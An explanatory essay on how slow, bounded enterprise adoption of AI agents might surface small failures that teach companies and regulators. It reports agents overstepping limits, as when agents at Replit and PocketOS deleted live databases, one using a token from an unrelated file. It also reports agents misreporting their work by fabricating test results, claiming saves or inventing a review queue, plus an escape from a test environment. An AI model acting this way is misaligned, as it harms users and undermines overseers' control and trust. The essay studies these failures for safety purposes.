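# Slow, cautious enterprise adoption of AI as a source of warning shots and institutional learning

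## The argument for learning from cautious adoption

Enterprise adoption of AI is the use of AI by companies and public bodies in their own work. Many organisations adopt it slowly, giving it narrow tasks and keeping people in charge of the risky steps. Some writers on AI policy see a safety benefit in this caution because it reveals failures while the damage is still small and gives companies and regulators time to learn before much depends on the systems.

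Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running code or changing records. This one can read the customer's message, look up the order and draft a refund, but it has no permission to pay. It drafts a refund of £480 for a £48 kettle because it copied the amount from the customer's mistyped email instead of the order record. The clerk who approves payments stops the refund and tells a manager, so the mistake only takes up some staff time. By the end of the week, the company has a new rule that the amount must come from the order record and no refund may exceed the price paid.

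DeepL, a language-technology company, advertises such a product, an agent that checks a refund request against the customer's account and the seller's policy. The seller can make the process pause there for a person's approval. Failures of about this size also happen. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, described one at Who Gives A Crap, a toilet-paper company that sent a subscriber an email with a typo, listing 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48. When the customer asked whether this was right, the company's agent confirmed the wrong figure when it should have corrected it or fetched a human. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the company shut the agent down as soon as someone flagged the error and said it had corrected the root cause.

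A repair like this protects one company's customers. The broader argument for cautious adoption is that many such episodes together prepare a society for AI failures that would do serious harm.

### Six conditions

The retailer practised bounded deployment, meaning it limited the AI's tasks, permissions and independence so that one failure could do only limited harm. Its wrong refund was an ordinary error. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck, as when a permission check stops an agent from erasing a customer database. A warning shot is an event that does limited harm and that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Institutional learning is a lasting change that an organisation or regulator makes to its rules, designs or habits because of experience, such as the retailer's new rule if it remains in use after the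 clerk who prompted it leaves.

For a cheap failure to help prevent a catastrophic one, six things have to go right:

1. **The failure occurs within the limits.** The agent errs where the damage stays small.
2. **Someone notices.** A clerk who approves every draft unread would have paid the £480.
3. **Those who notice tell others.** Otherwise each company has to make the mistake for itself.
4. **The failure is evidence about larger dangers.** This is most plausible where small and large failures have a common cause, meaning one underlying fault that produces several failures or defeats several safeguards at once. A miscopied number is weak evidence of anything grave. Reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, may be better evidence: an agent that closes complaints without resolving them, because its developers rewarded closed complaints, has a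 fault that could matter elsewhere.
5. **The lesson arrives in time.** It has to come before stronger systems take on work in which the same fault would do great harm.
6. **Someone with power acts on it.** A manager can change a refund rule, but some lessons need a developer or a legislature.

The probability that all six conditions in the chain hold cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, and it is usually lower. If each condition had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53 per cent of the time.

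Repetition can compensate for some weak links. Suppose a clerk catches one in five wrong drafts, at random, and the agent makes the same mistake twenty times. The chance that the clerk catches at least one is about 99 per cent. But if the clerk has no way of seeing that kind of mistake, all twenty go through. A large number of cautious users can therefore compensate for inattention, but not for a blind spot they all share. The following sections examine each link in turn.

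### Trial and error

The general idea is much older than language models, and its best-known advocate was the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky (1979), in the letter *Trial Without Error*, attacked the demand that nobody try a new technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that people who must know in advance how something will turn out can do nothing new. First models are rarely reliable, and their users find the faults. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, and more errors stay uncorrected.

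Wildavsky built this into a theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation, or central control of trials to prevent errors, with resilience, or many quick, decentralised trials and the capacity to recover from what goes wrong. In a review titled *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) quotes the book's central advice, that "one must sample the unknown in small doses". Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

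Cautious enterprise adoption looks like this advice put into practice, with thousands of companies each taking a small dose. But slowness alone is no virtue on Wildavsky's account, because companies learn by using AI, and one that leaves it alone gains only time. Short stresses that the theory also requires backups to fail independently of one another, or they don't divide the risk. Companies that rent the same model from the same developer are not running independent trials, however many there are.

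Short accepted the advice about small doses but objected to much of the rest. People discovered many hazards through scientific study and careful monitoring, and governments had to organise some of that monitoring in advance. Wildavsky's approach also counts total benefits and harms, with little attention to who bears them. Both objections apply to AI. Somebody has to pay for monitoring before any failures occur, and the person harmed by an agent's mistake is often a customer or a patient who never agreed to the experiment.

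There are also dangers for which trial and error is a poor method from the start. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, name four features that cause trouble:

- A trial may be so large that a single error endangers very many people.
- The harm may be irreversible.
- Evidence of harm may come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate.
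- There may be too many possible hazards to watch. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals.

Morone and Woodhouse nevertheless found the American record surprisingly good, and they credited part of it to regulators who put protections in place to limit damage, sometimes assumed the worst, and actively tested for harm rather than only waiting for errors. Bounded deployment is a protection of the first kind. It makes a trial smaller and easier to reverse, but does not by itself make slow evidence appear sooner.

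The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The writer Evgeny Morozov quoted its most quoted line in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this later difficulty to groups that form around a technology, gain an interest in its continued use, and obstruct control.

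Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think later writers have neglected. He advised decision-makers to favour choices they can correct later, keep several technologies available, prefer designs that tolerate error, and avoid dependence on a few very large installations. A refund agent on trial satisfies most of this, because the retailer can switch it off quickly and the clerks still know the work. If the retailer discovered the same problem two years later, after the clerks had left and the payment system had been rebuilt around the agent, it would be much harder to fix. Cautious adoption therefore avoids the dilemma only while the caution lasts, and only if the important failures occur during that period.

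### From staged release to iterative deployment

AI developers reached a similar idea when deciding how to release their models. OpenAI is a frontier developer, or laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. Over nine months it released four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to about 1.5 billion.

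Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the pauses left time to study each model size and use the findings in deciding about the next. OpenAI watched public forums and gave outside research groups access to the larger models. It found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but this had declined by mid-May. It saw no significant steps towards carrying any of it out.

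This evidence was real and easily obtained, but it came from the people who are easiest to watch. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. OpenAI also did not fully control the timetable, since students elsewhere replicated GPT-2 and one group published a similar model. Stability AI lost control of a later release faster. In 2022 it first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

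OpenAI later made a broader case for what it called iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) discussed the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. It favoured deploying successively stronger systems so that the public and its institutions could adapt and write regulation while the stakes were relatively low. By 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution. The company now argued that, if progress is continuous, developers learn to make the next system safe by studying the present one in use.

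The argument depends on that "if". People can learn about the next system from the present one only when the two fail in similar ways and there is enough time between them to absorb the lesson. OpenAI also earns money from releasing models, which is a reason to want others to test its premise. The company has since cited its own experience in support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it built better safeguards. OpenAI learned this inside the laboratory, before any customer was involved.

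Iterative deployment is the developer's decision about what to release and when, while cautious adoption is the customer's decision about how much to entrust to it. A customer can therefore be careful with a system that was released hastily, or hasty with one that was released carefully.

### Invention, adoption and diffusion

The customer's side of the argument comes mainly from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate four stages that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from software, in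 which the language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals who use the editor to make simple apps.

Each stage is limited to a different speed. A laboratory can improve a method quickly, but a firm has to rearrange work, train people and satisfy regulators. Electric power made little difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production around it. For AI, the essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, though the distinction between having access to a tool and relying on it does not depend on the exact figures.

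Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, would show up in minor tasks long before anyone gave the system real power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of September 2025, argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when it is deployed rather than when it is developed, so people outside the laboratories have many chances to shape the outcome. According to the original essay, those chances come about because organisations will expect reliable performance in less critical work before they let a system make consequential decisions. The essay gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, which would be shut down and redesigned immediately if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips.

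This is a persuasive description of how careful organisations behave, but it is less secure as a general rule, as one of the essay's own examples shows. A tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had looked accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition it was meant to predict. Medicine is slow to adopt complex models, yet this one reached patients before its fault was known, so slow adoption across a sector does not guarantee limited deployment in any particular hospital.

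Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow diffusion alone for safety. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates their argument about the speed of diffusion, which concerns jobs, from their argument about resilience to misuse. Among critics, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects do not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

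There are two main doubts about the chain of conditions. The first is that laboratories may advance whatever their customers do, and that internal deployment may open an internal-public gap. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including AI research, whether or not it ever releases the model. The internal-public gap is the developer's lead, in capability or in months, over the best model the public can use. The second doubt is that small failures may not resemble catastrophic ones, especially if a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to benefit from behaving badly (a "treacherous turn").

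## Setting limits that keep failures cheap but visible

Whether an AI agent's failures do little damage depends largely on decisions a company makes before giving the agent a real task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives detailed official advice on those decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It is not legally binding, and much of it concerns attackers, but it also covers agents that go wrong with no attacker involved.

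### Five choices, in order

The company first chooses which tasks to give its agents. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and to consider whether they could drop a repetitive process instead of automating it. They also recommend sorting an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility varies within a single job. At the retailer with the £480 kettle refund, a clerk can delete a draft in a second. To recover a refund it has already sent, the company has to write to the customer, who may not return the money. The company also cannot remove an email promising her £480 from her inbox.

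The second limit is on permissions. The usual principle is least privilege, or giving the agent only the access its task requires. The guidance illustrates the risk of broader access with an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had been able to write only to the software it was patching, it could not have changed the logs. The agencies also want the system to check permissions each time the agent acts, because an approval checked only at start-up may no longer hold when the agent relies on it. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

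The third choice is which actions a person must approve. The guidance reserves approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. It says the designers or operators should decide which actions these are, never the agent. An agent that has misjudged an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. For the retailer, the simplest rule is that a clerk approves every payment. Sending the clerk only refunds above £50 would take less of the clerk's time, but the agent could then make any number of £49 mistakes unseen.

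Fourth, the company decides what to record. Agents produce long, repetitive logs in which a reviewer can easily miss the important line, and some of their tools act outside the part of the system that the company monitors. The agencies recommend logging tool use, permission changes and the agent's decisions as well as its final output, and comparing the agent's own reports with independent records. They also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The retailer should also record how many tasks the agent completed without trouble, because a record of five bad refunds doesn't show whether they occurred in a hundred tasks or a hundred thousand.

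The last decision is when to widen the limits. The guidance describes a phased deployment in which the agent gains access and independence, and the company uses continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to pull back. It recommends keeping earlier versions so that the company can return to one that worked. It doesn't specify how many successful tasks justify the next phase, although that number matters a great deal.

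Overall, the agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A business that bought an agent to save money will feel pressure every quarter to put efficiency first.

### How cautious companies are

Most American companies have not yet reached the first of these choices. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in the collection period ending on 3 May, 19.8 per cent of businesses had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. The rate was 39.7 per cent in the information sector and around 14 per cent in retail. By early October the national figure had risen to 24.6 per cent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the bureau's data. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated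 a higher average of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees over the six most recent surveys.

Companies that use AI tend to use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, draws on a supplement to the same survey from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 57 per cent of adopters used AI in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions covered. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the adoption rate from 18 to 32 per cent, because big employers are more likely to adopt AI.

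Other surveys produce far higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in their organisations. McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while the Census Bureau samples American businesses of every size. Employees may also use AI where their employer reports none. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

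Census figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the bureau widened its question that month from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence", and nobody yet knows whether the new term will change the answers.

Adoption rates show how many firms use AI but little about how carefully they use it. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to tidy up emails or to run its payroll. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) looks at this more directly, using interviews with the teams behind 20 deployments and 86 survey responses from people who build agents, all about systems in regular use or on trial. Among those who answered the question, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before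 a person intervened, and 47 per cent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan it. One team's agent investigated software faults and wrote reports for engineers but could not change the live system. Other teams let agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where a mistake does no damage, and checked the result before using it. Many teams started with their own employees as users, because errors there did less harm and an expert was close by.

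This looks very much like bounded deployment, though the sample overstates its success. Respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks, and most had got an agent working. The data end in November 2025. Pan and colleagues offer their percentages as evidence of how practitioners think and warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

The teams restricted their agents because the agents made too many ordinary mistakes. About 38 per cent ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, while 3 per cent ranked governance first. Once better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, this reason for caution weakens, whether or not anyone has learned about the rarer and more dangerous failures.

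Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has usage data on a much larger number of agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a command, from customers who connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic estimated that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73 per cent had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model, so safeguards may be more or less common than the figures suggest. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo.

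Anthropic also followed users of Claude Code, its programming agent, as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. More experienced users also tended to set looser limits, although experience is supposed to teach caution. On complex tasks, where errors are harder to spot, 67 per cent of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest tasks.

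A more recent survey by the technology news site VentureBeat points the other way. It asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they let any of them change live systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the share either allowing this or preparing to within a year fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. In August, 32 per cent already allowed it for certain low-risk agents or changes, and 24 per cent were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

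The survey cannot establish why the share fell 19 points in a month. VentureBeat questioned separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members each month, so the figures do not show that any particular company changed its mind. August's 140 respondents included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share also fell within that group, from 88 to 61 per cent. The fall may reflect institutional learning from a serious incident involving OpenAI's own agents, which the company disclosed in late July, but respondents may equally have been reacting to their own bad experiences. Among organisations that test before deployment, 61 per cent had seen an AI feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. Respondents' spending plans barely changed, with 31 per cent in July and 30 per cent in August naming human review as the area of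 reliability spending that would grow most.

### What limits hide

A limit that prevents harm may also remove the evidence that harm was possible. A company can't learn how an agent would behave with payments if the agent never handles them, or see a fault that develops after fifty steps if the agent stops for a person after ten. Well-chosen instructions may also keep a model from trying something it would readily try without them.

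OpenAI has measured how large that last effect can be. In July 2026, some of its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure during a cyber security exercise, and ran the model with ChatGPT's system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the tendency "can drop" more than 100-fold with both in place. The figure comes from one kind of exercise that OpenAI designed after the incident, so it does not describe safeguards in general. It does show that a customer and a laboratory can see very different behaviour from the same model.

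Customers want safeguards to reduce failures, but that reduction is a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes that customers' minor troubles will reveal what a model is capable of. If safeguards cut failures 100-fold, customers would see one failure for every hundred that the unprotected model would have produced.

Some limits hide more evidence than others. Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above the price paid. If the agent requests £480 for a £48 kettle, the system refuses and logs the request, so the company loses nothing and has a record of what the agent tried to do. An instruction that stops the agent from making the request leaves no such record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to give priority to reviewing cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. A company learns more from a limit that blocks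 and records attempts than from one that makes them rarer, but a careful company would use both.

### How many tasks it takes to see a rare failure

A short calculation shows how much evidence disappears. Let *p* be the probability that an agent fails in a particular way on any one task. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without that failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, a company needs enough tasks to bring this down to 5 per cent:

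(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is very close to *n* = 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In a hypothetical case, the retailer's agent sometimes grants a refund that the policy forbids because doing so closes an angry customer's complaint faster. Under loose limits, it does this once in 1,000 tasks. A stricter system prompt and harness reduce the rate to one in 100,000. The retailer handles 200 refund requests a week, and 29 other firms of the same size use the same agent for the same work.

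| Failure rate | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one | One firm, 200 tasks a week | Thirty firms pooling records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 weeks | half a week |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.9 years | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 29 years | about 1 year |

The retailer would probably discover the problem within four months under loose limits, but would need about 29 years on its own under strict ones. If all 30 firms kept compatible records and shared them, discovery under strict limits would take about a year.

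The danger comes when the retailer widens the limits. After a year under the strict settings, it has completed 10,400 tasks, and there is a 90 per cent chance that it has seen no forbidden refund. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length is good evidence that the failure rate is below about one in 3,500. But this evidence applies only to the agent working within its limits, and provides almost no information about the failure rate without them. A manager might reasonably mistake the clean record for proof that the agent can be given more freedom. If the manager then removes the limits, the rate returns to one in 1,000, which means a forbidden refund every five weeks on average.

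The calculation rests on three assumptions, and in practice each of them tends to fail in a direction that makes learning slower.

- **The tasks are independent.** Real requests come in batches. If every ten requests are nearly identical, because they concern the same faulty kettle, then 3,000 tasks may teach the retailer little more than 300 different ones would.
- **The failure rate is constant.** Developers replace their models, and a new model can behave differently in the same job. Pan and colleagues found teams keeping old models running because newer ones broke their agents. If the retailer's model changes every six months, it completes only 5,200 tasks with each version and can expect to see only failures more common than about one in 1,700. Thirty firms together could reach about one in 52,000.
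- **Someone notices every failure.** A clerk who catches one forbidden refund in five needs five times as many tasks, or 75 weeks instead of 15 under the loose limits.

Pooling failure data also requires the firms' agents to be comparable. If thirty companies have different permissions and different customers, each has its own failure rate, and the combined rate is a poor guide to any one of them. Each firm must also report how many tasks it ran, including the uneventful ones.

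### Recovering some of the evidence

One remedy is to widen the limits in stages and treat each stage as a new experiment. The retailer could keep the strict settings for most refunds and loosen them for those under £20, with the payment system blocking anything larger. If half of the refund requests qualify, the agent completes 100 a week under the loose settings. After 30 weeks, the retailer has a 95 per cent chance of having seen at least one forbidden refund. It should expect about three, costing no more than £60 in total. If they occur, the retailer can restore the old limits the same day, having found a problem that would probably have stayed hidden for years under the strict settings.

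This works to the extent that the agent behaves with £20 as it would with £2,000. That seems very likely for copying errors, but if a model responds to how much it stands to gain, its behaviour with small sums would be a poor guide to its behaviour with large ones. The retailer must also restart the count at each stage, because success with £20 refunds under one set of permissions does not show that the agent will succeed under another.

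Deliberate testing is faster. The retailer could write 3,000 imaginary refund requests and run them over a weekend in a sandbox, with the loose settings and no connection to real money. It could also focus the test on customers likely to cause trouble. If the failure is ten times as common with angry customers, 300 requests written in their voice would give the same 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That would show that the fault exists, but to estimate how often it will appear, the retailer would also need to know how many of its real customers are angry. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends sandbox trials in its guidance, along with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's comparison was also a deliberate test, because the company had to run the model without its safeguards to measure their effect.

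According to the same guidance, agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and current evaluations capture only part of the conditions of real use. Many VentureBeat respondents met some version of this problem when their AI features passed internal tests and then failed with customers. A test without the usual safeguards also needs strong containment, as OpenAI discovered when the agents in its July evaluations got out. A company without an AI laboratory's security staff would do better to test with false records and no internet connection than to give a capable agent loose permissions on its real network.

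## Detecting failures and near misses inside companies

A company can learn of a failure in several ways. Software may raise an alert as it happens, someone may find it later in the logs, or a customer may complain. Some damage is too obvious to overlook, and sometimes an employee finds a failure while looking for something else. Each route tends to catch certain kinds of failure and leaves the company a different amount of time to respond.

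At the retailer, an alert catches the £480 refund within a second because someone thought to compare refunds with prices. If the agent instead refunds £48 for a kettle that the customer never sent back, that alert doesn't catch it. A clerk reading the week's logs might. A complaint is unlikely, since customers write in when they receive too little money but usually not when they receive too much. A company that relies on complaints will therefore undercount its agent's mistakes in customers' favour.

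Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, asked 202 IT and security leaders how quickly they could respond when an AI agent acted outside its intended scope. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 32.2 per cent could detect and contain the behaviour automatically within minutes, while 54.5 per cent needed hours and manual work. A response within hours is fast enough to correct most wrong refunds, but too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Only seven organisations said they most often first heard of such behaviour from a customer or partner, which is mildly reassuring, though respondents could report only the failures they knew about.

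### What companies miss

The hardest failures to find leave behind work that looks normal. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected examples from public posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. In one, an AI system reported win rates and profits from trading-strategy tests it had never run. In another, a coding agent said it had saved some files and repeated the claim when the user asked twice. It had saved nothing, and the user lost the data when the system condensed the agent's working memory.

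Other failures leave no usable record. Just over 46 per cent of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a full audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, and 47 per cent had no reliable list of their agents. A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 54 per cent of organisations had between one and 100 unapproved agents, and companies cannot review the logs of agents they don't know about.

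Companies may also blame a person for the agent's mistake. When the retailer's clerk approves a bad refund, the payment record carries the clerk's name. The same happens when an agent works through an employee's account. In EMA's survey, 32.2 per cent of respondents required a separate identity for each agent but did not consistently enforce this. Employees who use AI privately also take the blame for its errors. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could stop AI in a crisis* reports that ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, found that one in three organisations do not require staff to disclose their use of AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a more troubling case, in which Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then attributed the approval to the user.

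The evaluation group METR catalogues cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue leaves out ordinary mistakes, so this proportion does not apply to agent failures in general. But the cases of deception show why a company should not rely on an agent's own report of what it did.

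A company can estimate how many failures it is missing by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose the retailer's alerts identify 20 wrong refunds in one month and a separate log review identifies 15, with 10 on both lists. The review caught half of the refunds the alerts caught, so it probably catches about half of all wrong refunds, and the total is probably about 30. The retailer has found 25 of them and missed about five. This estimate assumes that a refund missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. A refund with a convincing false explanation in the log would get past both, and the true total would be higher.

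### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but it still had the access it needed to make them. It wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the project. There had been warning signs. According to Tom's Hardware, he had already complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data. The agent also fabricated test results and wrongly stated that nobody could reverse the deletion, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's own introductory guide described how to return a project and its database to an earlier state. A less persistent user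 might have accepted the loss, but according to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the guide's method despite the agent's advice and got the data back.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists the repairs as separated databases and safer rollback. These changes protect every Replit customer, including those who never heard of the incident, but not people who use other companies' tools.

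Nine months later, a similar failure involving a different combination of products occurred at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the accident to 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

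The agent found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. According to an account on bubbles.town, the token was meant for adding and removing web domains but could also delete live storage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups) in 9 seconds* describes two further weaknesses. Railway did not ask for confirmation before a deletion, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so one call removed both in nine seconds.

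Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, which nobody needed a monitoring system to notice. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that, when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. Such a list is less useful to an investigation than it seems, because a model generates the explanation when asked and may get it wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises similar caution and notes that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of joining the online discussion of Crane's post, which had 4.5 million views. A small company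 without that audience might have waited longer.

Crane emphasized Railway's design more than the model's decision. PocketOS could revoke the token and keep copies of its data elsewhere, but only Railway, its supplier, could add a confirmation step or issue narrower tokens. Much of the lesson could therefore protect other customers only after Railway learned of the problem and changed its design.

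In the third case, an agent controlled the treasury of a cryptocurrency token, and a stranger asked it for four SOL, the currency of the Solana network. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the agent sent 5.2 per cent of the token's total supply, worth about $270,000, and that the token's price then fell by 60 per cent. Anybody watching the price could see that something had gone wrong. The agent could evidently make a payment of that size on its own, and a cap like the retailer's would have stopped the payment.

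The last failure was much harder to notice. Over several months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia, were in a review queue. It supplied ticket numbers and promised decisions within 48 to 72 hours, but it had no such queue. The deception ended when the user challenged it. It mostly wasted one person's time, but the same behaviour in a bank's or insurer's complaints department could leave customers waiting for help that nobody had arranged. An alert for deletions or large payments would not detect it, because each message looks like ordinary customer service.

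### How many companies report failures

65 per cent of EMA's respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. TechInformed breaks this down into 29 per cent who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36 per cent who reported a near miss. Just over a third knew of no such action, and 1 per cent were unsure.

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that the sample came from organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa that were deploying or evaluating agents. EMA prepared the report for Cequence, which sells protection against misbehaving agents. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Few respondents were unsure whether agents had overreached, even though nearly half had no reliable list of their agents, so some of those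 who knew of no overreach probably could not have known of any. However, "outside its intended scope" can cover trivial events as well as dangerous ones.

Survey wording matters a great deal. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, only 8 per cent of respondents said their agents never exceeded their permissions, so up to 92 per cent might have counted as affected. Only 16 per cent were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

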